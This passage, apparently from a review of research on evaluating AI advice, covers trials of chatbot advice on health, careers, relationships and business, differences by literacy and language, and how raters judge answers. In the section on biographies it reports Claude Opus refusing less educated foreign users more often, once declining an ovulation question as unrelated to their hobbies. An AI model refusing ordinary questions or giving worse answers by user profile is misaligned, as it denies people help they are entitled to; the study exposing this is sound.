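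Surveys that compare users with non-users can't separate the effect of the advice from differences between the people in each group. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) surveyed people with chronic health conditions and compared active users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, with non-users. High medication adherence was more common among users (92%) than non-users (76%). The chatbot may have helped, but people who use an app regularly may also be better at taking their medication regularly.

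### The UK trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after people take a personal problem to an ordinary chatbot. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 UK adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. People in eight randomly assigned groups then each discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. These groups differed in whether the researchers told the model to stress safety, told it to give concrete steps, or gave it personal information about the participant. A ninth group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

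Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back for a second survey. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the advice. Telling the model to give concrete steps made no reliable difference to that share, while giving it personal information raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group reported following them.

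People were not noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher. A model judge rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other matters into one well-being score, on which one unit is roughly a standard deviation. The table gives differences in how much the score changed, with 95% intervals in brackets:

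| Comparison | Right after the chat | 2–3 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice vs hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice vs hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed vs didn't, personal advice | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed vs didn't, hobby chat | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

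Discussing a problem was slightly worse for well-being at first than discussing a hobby, and no better later. The intervals are narrow enough that a lasting advantage of even a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely, so the trial was probably large enough to detect one.

The last two rows show why the comparison group matters. People who followed the personal advice felt better than those who didn't, but the gap was at least as large among people whose advice was about a hobby. Perhaps following almost any suggestion is good for people, or those who were already ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have said they followed the advice and felt better because they thought the researchers expected it, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge.

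Because the trial compared advice with a hobby chat, it would have found no difference if both kinds of conversation had helped people equally. A lasting benefit from both seems unlikely, because well-being returned roughly to its starting level, but the trial had no group without a conversation, so this is uncertain. The well-being score is also very broad. Someone who followed advice to ask for different shifts might have got them and still slept no better two weeks later. The trial is good evidence that one conversation does not improve well-being in general, but it did not test whether people solved the problems they had asked about.

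The study also found no sign of widespread harm. About 6% to 8% of people in each group got markedly worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. Because the rate was similar in the hobby group, these figures don't suggest that the advice caused the decline. But the researchers used a filter, which an ordinary chatbot may not have, to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. They estimate that about 1% of participants would otherwise have received at least one such reply.

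The team has since enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and added Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the Japanese news report *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, 山下 (2026) writes that between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who discussed a problem followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group, and that the trial still found no lasting gain in well-being, so the result is not specific to GPT-4o.

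### Five days of advice about relationships

One conversation may not be enough to change much. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither.

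After the first day, people with the two personalised versions were less willing to take the advice than people with the plain one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version with a memory had no stored information yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Willingness then rose in all three groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence, and the group with profiles largely caught up with the plain group. In the UK trial, by contrast, personal information slightly increased the share of people who followed the advice, but participants there reported what they had done, whereas participants here reported their attitude to the advice.

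By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Those who used the plain version or the version with a memory had also become less comfortable asking people. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how attitudes would have changed without one. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone's relationships improved, though a developer who saw only the rising usefulness ratings might assume that they had.

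### A well-being app for students

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found some gains from repeated use of an AI. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to go on a waiting list. They asked students in the app group to use it at least two days a week. The app's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, talked with students about their mood and suggested short activities, such as paying someone a compliment, listing three good things or taking a walk.

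By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. The app users' loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience grew more. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not change significantly. Most of the gains barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so with this many outcomes, one or two may be due to chance.

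Two of the six researchers are employees and board members of the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, reported no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, which makes the analysis easier to check.

The student trial may have had better results than the UK trial because it used repeated activities rather than a single conversation, but it also had an easier comparison. Its control group was on a waiting list, so they got no attention from an app and knew they were missing out, while the UK control group had a pleasant chat with the same model. Cachia and colleagues accept that some of the gain may come from feeling supported or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Giving the control group a plain chatbot, or the same activities on paper,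 would help to separate these explanations.

Only 43% of the students in the app group met the minimum of two days a week throughout. The researchers rightly kept everyone in the analysis, so their result is the effect of being offered the app, whether or not students used it. They report average use of 3.49 days a week, although their figures for each two-week period imply about 2.6. Students copied the numbers behind both averages from the app's activity log.

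### Discharge letters that patients can read

*Evaluating the impact of easy-to-understand patient letters after discharge* (Riemenschneider, Rettich and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 738 people who had left a heart hospital in Dresden in 2019 and 2020. All received the usual discharge letter, and 363 also received an easy-to-read one by post.

Software produced these letters without a language model, by matching the hospital's codes for each patient's diagnoses and treatments to passages that medical editors had written and checked. Riemenschneider and colleagues consider this an advantage over AI because nobody has to check each letter.

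Soon afterwards, patients filled in a questionnaire on how easy they find it to understand and use health information. Those who got the extra letter averaged 11.3 out of 16, compared with 10.5 for the others, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Health literacy was "inadequate" for 20% of patients who got the extra letter and 30% of those who didn't.

Random assignment largely resolves the researchers' concern that they can't prove cause and effect because they measured health literacy only once. A bigger problem is that the 738 patients are only those who returned the questionnaire, and about an eighth of them left too many questions blank to receive a score. The scores also reflect how well patients thought they could cope with health information. The trial did not measure whether they took their tablets correctly or stayed out of hospital, so it shows a gain in confidence that may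 or may not have led to better health.

The comparison is still a good model for chatbot trials because the second group received what patients normally get. Researchers could repeat the trial with letters written by a language model and also count later hospital admissions.

### Missing answers and short follow-ups

All these trials relied on people's own accounts. "I followed the advice" might mean that someone went for one walk or that they left their job, and people may exaggerate to please the researchers. Records, such as the date of a password change or a collected prescription, are better evidence where they are available.

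Dropout can also change the result, even when both groups lose the same number of people. Suppose each group starts with 100 people and 30 leave. Of the 70 who remain in each group, 42 improve with the advice and 35 improve without it, an apparent benefit of 10 percentage points. If everyone who left the comparison group improved and nobody who left the advice group did, the true totals would be 42 of 100 with the advice and 65 of 100 without it. In the opposite case, they would be 72 and 35. Such extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the result depends on the people who left. About 28% of the students in the Flourish trial did not complete the final survey, while the UK trial lost about 5% of its participants, so dropout is a greater concern in the Flourish trial.

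Short follow-ups can make a benefit look more lasting than it is. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among people who had used it and by 7.3 points in the control group, a smaller gap than after seven days. Most people get over a breakup eventually, so the main benefit may be feeling better sooner, which is still worthwhile. Measuring distress only at one week would overstate the lasting difference, while measuring it only after a year might show no difference.

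Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports a longer trial that followed new and expectant mothers for a year and found that access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression. But researchers can't run a trial for 40 years to learn whether advice about a pension was good. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used a simulation instead. They asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, gave these to language models, and calculated what would happen to people who followed the answers. According to MIT Sloan, the simulated people kept asking for advice and following it from age 22 to 89. This method tests the advice on realistic questions without a long wait, but real people lose interest, panic when markets fall or can't spare the money. The simulation therefore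 estimates the effect of following the advice, and the effect of offering it could be much smaller.

### When an earlier measure will do

Researchers often measure a proxy, an early sign that stands in for the outcome they care about. This is defensible if there is good evidence that changing the proxy changes the outcome, and if the advice is unlikely to do harm in some other way. For most people with a hacked email account, signing the intruder out of every device and changing the password is a good proxy for keeping the intruder out. Researchers can check it the same day instead of waiting to see whether anyone reads the emails. But if the intruder is an abusive partner, losing access could provoke them to violence, and the same check would still count the advice as a success, so a trial would have to measure safety as well.

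One measure in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* was how prepared patients felt right after a chat, which is a weaker proxy for benefit. Asking patients after the appointment whether they had raised their main concern would take only a few days longer and come much closer to measuring a benefit.

A proxy can also correlate with the outcome without causing it. In the UK trial, the share of people who followed the advice would have been a misleading proxy for well-being. People who followed the advice felt better, but although discussing a personal problem raised that share by 16 percentage points compared with the hobby chat, well-being was no higher.

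## How results differ by literacy, language and education

Advice can improve the average result of a trial while leaving some people worse off. This can happen because a model answers the same question differently depending on what it knows about the user, or because people who get the same advice use it differently. People also describe the same problem in different words, and some descriptions get worse answers. These causes need different remedies. For example, retraining a model to treat users equally would do little for someone who gets a good list of suggestions and picks the worst one.

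### The same question from different users

Researchers can test whether a model treats people differently by keeping the question fixed and changing only the person asking it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. One biography described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and another described Alexei, from a "small village in Russia", who had little schooling, wrote imperfect English and liked fishing and old cars.

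GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered fewer questions about misconceptions correctly when given a biography of a user with less education or weaker English than when given no biography. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It refused to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, on the grounds that the question was unrelated to fishing, cars or village life.

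In a further test, the researchers matched the biographies' wording and hobbies so that they differed mainly in education and country. The table shows the share of science questions each model got right:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| American, more educated | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| American, less educated | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96% | 95% | 77% |
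| Iranian, less educated | 95% | 69% | 66% |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else, while GPT-4's results hardly varied. Llama 3 did worse with every biography than with none, and its results fell more for the educated American than for the less educated one. The drop may simply be due to irrelevant personal details in the prompt.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the user biographies in their study were caricatures and that few people introduce themselves this way. But a chatbot with memory can carry personal details from one conversation into the next, so the problem could arise even when users don't introduce themselves.

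No known study has repeated this experiment with current models. The closest recent test covers race and gender instead of education. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for health, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's identity through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male".

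The type of signal affected the answers more than the group it indicated. Changes in the answers had a correlation of 0.98 when the researchers used the same type of signal for Black and White users, but only 0.66 when they used different types for the same race. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some signals and White users with others. A study that signals low education in only one way, such as through Alexei's biography, may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats less educated people in general.

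### The same advice in different hands

A trial with small businesses in Kenya provides the best evidence that similar advice can help some people and harm others. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave half of 640 entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The other half got training guides from the International Labour Organization. The adviser answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and the average user received nearly two dozen suggestions.

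The latest version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that an AI adviser had no significant average effect on businesses' revenue and profits. But businesses that had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those above it may have done over 15% better.

The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the adviser had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. After correction for testing several results, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between the two groups. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the researchers' article for managers, reports the 15% gain without mentioning this uncertainty.

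Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker businesses more often cut prices or spent more on advertising. Among the stronger ones, an internet café began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

A price cut can reduce profit. Suppose a kiosk sells 50 meals a day for 100 shillings each, and each meal costs 80 shillings to make. The daily profit is 1,000 shillings. At 90 shillings a meal, the kiosk would have to sell 100 meals to make the same profit. An owner who knows the cost of a meal can work this out before cutting the price.

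Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger entrepreneurs had better judgement about which suggestions suited their business. That is plausible, but the trial randomised access to the adviser, not the choice of suggestions. In a December 2023 version, they had instead attributed the losses to weaker businesses seeking help with harder problems. Money could also be part of the explanation, since anyone can lower a price today, but gaming accessories or a backup power supply must be paid for in advance. Some owners may have recognised the better suggestion but been unable to afford it.

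The trial compared businesses by past performance rather than by their owners' literacy, and only 10% of the entrepreneurs had never been to college. People with less education might have the same trouble choosing from a list that participants in the Oxford medical trial had, but that would need a separate test.

A better adviser might ask what a meal costs to make before suggesting a discount, or offer one suggestion instead of five. David Holtz, one of the researchers, said there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice better, according to Columbia Business School.

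### The same problem in different words

People who write with difficulty may get worse answers from a model even when it has no other information about them. To test this, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, added typos, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or dramatic language to patients' messages without meaning to change the medical facts. They then asked four models whether the patient could manage at home.

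The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the changes led to 7% to 9% more suggestions of self-care. In the paper's own figures, typos raised the rate of changes towards less care by only 1.0 percentage point, which could be chance. They raised the overall rate of changed answers about self-care by 7.0 points, but that includes changes in either direction. Dramatic language had a clearer effect, raising the rate of changes towards less care by 6.5 points and the overall rate by 12.9 points.

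By contrast, a later study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that most of the five models it tested recommended unnecessary care more often than ten physicians did. Changes in wording often made this worse.

How often the models recommended self-care to begin with may explain part of the conflict. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), from the same group, tested nearly the same models as the first study, and they hardly ever recommended self-care. Almost any change in their answers therefore had to be towards recommending it more. It isn't safe to assume which way another model's answers would change.

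The 2026 study is better evidence that wording matters at all. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original messages (91.7% to 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the language was dramatic. The researchers also looked at only the cases in which most physicians made the same decision before and after the rewording. On these cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0, averaged over changes in tone and gender. All five models tested are now well out of date.

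*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worded each of 60 low-risk medical questions in two ways, one with accurate medical terms and a clear structure, and the other in less technical, less organised language. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more missing information.

Answers to the less technical questions scored 0.12 points worse on missing key information and 0.08 points worse on missing practical guidance. Two medically trained researchers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

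The difference is small. The gap between the best and worst models was nearly seven times as large, at 0.79 points, so a user's choice of chatbot may matter more than their vocabulary. Some of the omissions may have been sensible. Someone who asks in plain words about a vaccine may not want to know how it produces immunity, though they still need to know who should get it. Xu and colleagues did not test which answers people understood better.

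Weak English can also affect what a chatbot writes on a person's behalf. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese writing requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave the translations to 34 open models. The researchers rated each translation from 1 to 4 on aspects such as content, vocabulary and spelling. A one-point increase on a single aspect was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

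The models generally did not copy spelling mistakes, but they tended to reproduce weak organisation and limited vocabulary. This could matter to a tenant who asks a chatbot to write to their landlord because they find formal English difficult. However, the instructions for the lowest level of content called for vague or off-topic ideas, so some of the loss may come from missing information, which would also hurt a native speaker. In either case, a chatbot could restate the problem and ask whether it has understood before writing anything.

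### Other languages and speech

Asking in a language other than English isn't always a disadvantage. In *MIRA*, four of the five general models gave slightly more complete answers in Chinese than in English, and Llama 3.3 did the reverse. Of the two medical models, Med42 left out a serious amount of information in 45% of its Chinese answers and 24% of its English ones, while HuatuoGPT-3 did so in 7% and 9%.

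Chinese is a favourable case because models can learn from so much Chinese text. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) notes that models' abilities often vary between languages because the training data over-represents some of them. A good result in Chinese is therefore weak evidence that results would be good in Bengali, and even weaker evidence for a language with little published writing.

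A chatbot can give spoken answers to people who read little in any language. *KrishokBondhu* (2025) is a telephone service that answers Bengali farmers' spoken questions about topics such as crop diseases. Its developers devised their own evaluation because no standard set of farming questions existed in Bengali. Krishi Sathi, which Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering*, offers Indian farmers text and speech in Hindi and English. It answers in under six seconds on average.

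A farmer who gets pesticide advice by phone has to remember the dose after hanging up, because there is no text to look back at. A good test would have farmers hear the advice once, then measure out the dose with their own equipment. It should include speakers of regional dialects, whose words the software may mishear.

### How an average gain can hide a loss

Suppose a chatbot helps people recover hacked accounts, and a quarter of its users have trouble reading. With invented figures, the share who get their account back might be:

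| Users | Usual source of help | Chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger readers (75%) | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Weaker readers (25%) | 40% | 32% | −8 points |
| Everyone | 55% | 60.5% | +5.5 points |

The chatbot has made a quarter of its users less likely to get their accounts back, but a report that gave only the bottom row would make it look successful.

An online study would probably make the loss even harder to see. Many of the trials of AI advice recruited people through websites such as Prolific. About a quarter of adults have literacy at or below Level 1, and they are unlikely to sign up for work that consists of reading instructions and filling in questionnaires. If weaker readers made up only 5% of the sample, the average gain from the same chatbot would be 9.1 points.

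Researchers can give the few weaker readers in a sample more weight so that the sample matches the population, but this adds no information about them. If 5% of an online sample of 1,000 people are weaker readers, the trial has 50 of them, or 25 in each half. A fall from 40% to 32% in this group would then mean eight people instead of ten.

Ayre and colleagues argue that studies of AI health communication neglect equity and should involve the groups with most to gain, including older adults and people with intellectual disabilities. They discuss an experiment by Holderried and colleagues in which simplified hospital letters improved comprehension. The participants were actors trained to play patients, so the result is limited evidence of how well a tired patient who reads poorly would understand the letters.

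### Why comparing groups takes more people

A trial large enough to detect an average effect is usually too small to show whether the effect differs between groups. Suppose half the participants are weaker readers. Each group's estimate comes from half as many people, so its typical chance error is √2 times the error in the overall average. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's combines their errors, which increases the error by another factor of √2. The error in the difference is therefore twice the error in the average. Because chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes four times as many people.

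More generally, if *q* is the share of weaker readers,

sample needed for the difference = sample needed for the average ÷ [*q* × (1 − *q*)] × (average effect ÷ difference)²

The table applies this to a trial with equal numbers in the advice and comparison groups, an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations and an 80% chance of detecting the result:

| Result to detect | Weaker readers in the sample | People needed |
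|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.2 | Any share | 785 |
| Difference of 0.2 between groups | 50% | 3,140 |
| Difference of 0.2 between groups | 25% | 4,190 |
| Difference of 0.2 between groups | 5% | 16,500 |
| Difference of 0.1 between groups | 50% | 12,600 |

The Kenyan trial found a difference of just over 0.2 standard deviations with only 640 people. It surveyed each business up to seven times, including three times before the adviser was available, which removes much of the chance variation. Even so, small trials that find a significant difference tend to overestimate its size.

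The more groups a study compares, the more likely it is that some difference will look significant by chance. Otis and colleagues compared entrepreneurs by past performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only past performance made a significant difference, and correcting for the three comparisons raised its p-value from 0.01 to 0.03. A team that tried 20 groupings and reported only the most striking one would have much weaker evidence.

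Researchers also have to test directly whether a benefit differs between groups. A benefit that is statistically significant among 900 stronger readers but not among 100 weaker ones may be just as large in both groups, because the estimate for the smaller group has a wider margin of error.

It would help to choose one or two groupings in advance and recruit extra people from the smaller group, perhaps through libraries or adult education classes. For a given sample size, equal numbers of weaker and stronger readers give the most precise comparison, and weighting can then correct the population average. The results should include the effect in each group, the difference between those effects and the margins of error. If the trial is too small for a useful comparison, researchers should report that they don't know whether weaker readers benefit, instead of reporting "no difference".

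### Adapting answers without guessing who can read

There are good reasons to give different people different explanations. Someone who can't read the answer needs to hear it. Readers understood summaries shaped by their own questions slightly better than a standard version, and people who already know a subject tend to skip parts of a simple text.

Models can adapt their wording without changing their advice. Xu and colleagues tested a prompt telling models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the language. Missing information fell by about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus, but rose slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These averages include the technical questions, so they don't show whether the gap between the two kinds of question narrowed.

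Inferring a user's literacy from their profile or writing is much riskier. Bad spelling may come from dyslexia, a cracked phone screen or a second language. Suppose 26% of users have low literacy, and a chatbot correctly identifies 80% of them but misclassifies 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it would label 356 as having low literacy, and 148 of those labels (about 42%) would be wrong. If the chatbot then simplified its answers to those users by leaving out details, a nurse typing in a hurry might not get the dose she asked about. A memory feature could repeat the mistake in every later conversation.

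Ayre and colleagues cite the Universal Medication Schedule, a standard way of writing when to take medicines, which can help patients take them correctly. It helps older people and those with low health literacy most, but pharmacists can use it for everyone, so they don't have to guess who needs it.

A chatbot could offer every user more detail or a spoken version, and ask whether they can get to the settings. Their answer would be more useful than a guess about their education. Asking would help a professor who has never opened the settings menu as much as someone who left school at 14.

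## Who should judge the advice

Experts can check whether advice is true, but they may not know whether a particular tenant could afford to follow it. Lay raters, who have no professional training in the subject, can say where an answer confused them but may not notice a mistake in it. Lived-experience raters have been in the situation the advice is about, so they can name obstacles the other two groups might not think of. Model judges and simulated users are much cheaper than people, but someone has to check that they behave like the people they replace. Any of these raters can misjudge an answer if they know too little about the person who asked for it.

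### The same answer for different people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The example comes from *Safe for Whom?*, a study by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They used GPT-4o to turn Reddit posts into questions anyone might ask about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, such as income and debt. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as little money,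 a chronic illness and few friends.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the people in the profiles. It considered how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. The average scores were:

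| User the judge had in mind | GPT-5, health | Claude, health | Gemini, health | GPT-5, finance | Claude, finance | Gemini, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Identical answers scored about two points lower when the judge knew that the user was highly vulnerable, on a scale where 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". By comparison, the three models' scores never differed by more than half a point on the same subject and type of user.

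The scores all come from a model, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check them against experts' scores. They advise caution about the exact numbers. o3 may mark down almost any answer after reading that the user is ill, poor and alone. Doctors and financial advisers could test this by scoring the same answers, along with some written specifically for the vulnerable users. If o3 rated even the tailored answers unsafe and the professionals did not, the two-point drop would be partly due to o3's scoring.

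A low score also doesn't mean that the chatbot reasoned badly, because it can't account for an eating disorder that nobody has mentioned. But it could have asked, and the danger to the user is the same whether or not its reasoning was at fault.

### Adding the circumstances to the question

Real users may mention some of these facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five of them to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts from two rankings of the 14 factors. Ten professionals per topic ranked the factors by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per topic ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

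Adding up to five facts as context raised the score for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, which was still about one point lower than when the judge did not know who was asking.

The choice of ranking made no significant difference because the two were so similar. On average, their top five lists shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. This is encouraging if people behave as they say they would. But participants in the Oxford medical trial often left out important details at first. Someone asking about getting in shape may not think their medical history is relevant, or may not want to mention it.

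The remaining gap may exist because five facts are too few, because the models did not use some of the facts they were given, or because the judge is too harsh on answers to vulnerable people. Giving the models all 14 facts would help separate these explanations, because the gap should disappear if missing information was the only problem.

Kempermann and colleagues recommend showing evaluators a full user profile even when the question contains some context. That is sensible for judging safety, but the profiles need to be realistic. Professionals wrote the profiles used in the study, with only three for each level of vulnerability in each topic. People living in those circumstances might have described different risks.

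### What each group looks for

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared the criteria that five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote for judging chatbot answers. The lay users had previously had help from such professionals. Each person and model wrote criteria for three requests, first after reading only the request and again after seeing three answers.

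For one request about breakfast cereal, a dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted it to list every ingredient and nutrition fact. One model's criterion was "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar, which is hard to score because it doesn't say what a correct assessment would contain.

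Lay users paid more attention to layout and simple language, and some asked whether the food would fit their budget. Only dietitians wrote criteria about follow-up questions before seeing any answers, averaging 2.6 each. They wanted the chatbot to find out about a person's dietary history and state of mind, which might have revealed the 17-year-old's anorexia.

The paper's summary overstates the division between experts who care about facts and users who care about clarity. After seeing the answers, dietitians wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about making them understandable, while lay users wrote 1.8. With only five people in each group, one or two dietitians who wrote many criteria could account for the difference. But experts can evidently notice unclear writing when they see it. One dietitian told the chatbot not to use the term "glycemic index", while a model added a criterion requiring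 an explanation of it.

Seeing the answers also had a disadvantage, because all three groups began to write criteria about whatever the answers contained. Only the people, not the models, also added criteria about things the answers lacked. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any answers. The experts who drafted the *HelpBench* rubrics could look at two model answers for each question, which may have made it easier to overlook facts that both answers omitted.

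Nine of the ten lay users had a university degree, so their preferences may be a poor guide to the needs of the quarter of adults with the lowest literacy.

### Legal standards from both sides

Hagan's *Measuring What Matters* used input from both users and professionals to develop standards for answers to legal questions. Forty-six community members tested AI legal tools, 21 legal professionals ranked the importance of quality criteria, and legal experts rated real AI answers. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* lists the project's 22 initial criteria. They include plain language, actionable steps and "empowerment", meaning that an answer encourages people to deal with a legal problem instead of avoiding it. These three correspond closely to comprehensibility, actionability and willingness to act.

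Users and professionals agreed that citations to laws and cases were a low priority. Warnings were more contentious. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab, lawyers and regulators routinely consider disclaimers essential, but Hagan found that too many warnings can discourage people from acting.

Recognising some dangers still takes professional knowledge. In many US states, for example, tenants may withhold rent if the landlord fails to make necessary repairs. A tenant might rate advice to do this as clear and easy to follow, since it only requires them to stop paying, but a tenant who gets the procedure wrong can be evicted.

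Hagan argues that a slightly less precise answer can be more valuable than an accurate one that doesn't tell people what to do. One of Hagan's examples of a useful answer tells a tenant to respond to a legal notice within a short period, "often 7 days", and adds that the time may differ. But Hagan reports that wrong deadlines were among the most harmful errors. A tenant with five days to respond could remember only the seven-day figure.

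### Who notices bias

Different groups can also reach very different verdicts on the same answers. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, had three groups look for bias in the answers of Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model that is now obsolete. The raters were 11 physicians, nine experts in health equity (the absence of unfair differences in health between groups) and 262 consumers. The team also created EquityMedQA, a collection of questions designed to provoke biased answers. All three groups rated a mixture of these and ordinary medical questions, with about three raters from each group for most answers:

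| Rater group | Answers that a majority called biased | Individual ratings of "biased" |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 1.7% | 8% |
| Health equity experts | 8% | 22% |
| Consumers | 21% | 43% |

Consumers reported bias in about 12 times as many answers as physicians did when each answer was judged by majority vote, but about five times as often when each rating was counted separately. Reporting only one of these comparisons could make the gap between the groups look much smaller or larger.

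The ratings also varied with the consumers' age. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over. A company could therefore make the same model look much less biased by recruiting older raters.

There was no answer key to show which group was right. Consumers may have noticed problems from their own experience that experts missed, or they may have reported bias whenever they were unsure or an answer was poor for other reasons. But experts did miss some bias. In a separate test with nine questions, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and White patients have different skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Across all the rating tasks, physicians spent a median of about a minute per item, and Pfohl and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made raters less sensitive.

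### How to measure agreement

Researchers usually report how well their raters agreed, but the result depends heavily on the statistic. For the physicians' ratings of bias, Randolph's kappa was 0.79, which looks good. Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was 0.06, barely better than chance. Both have this basic form:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

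They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose two raters label 100 answers as "biased" or "fine", in one set where bias is common and another where it is rare:

| | Both say "biased" | They disagree | Both say "fine" | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias is common | 46 | 8 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Bias is rare | 2 | 8 | 90 | 0.84 | 0.29 |

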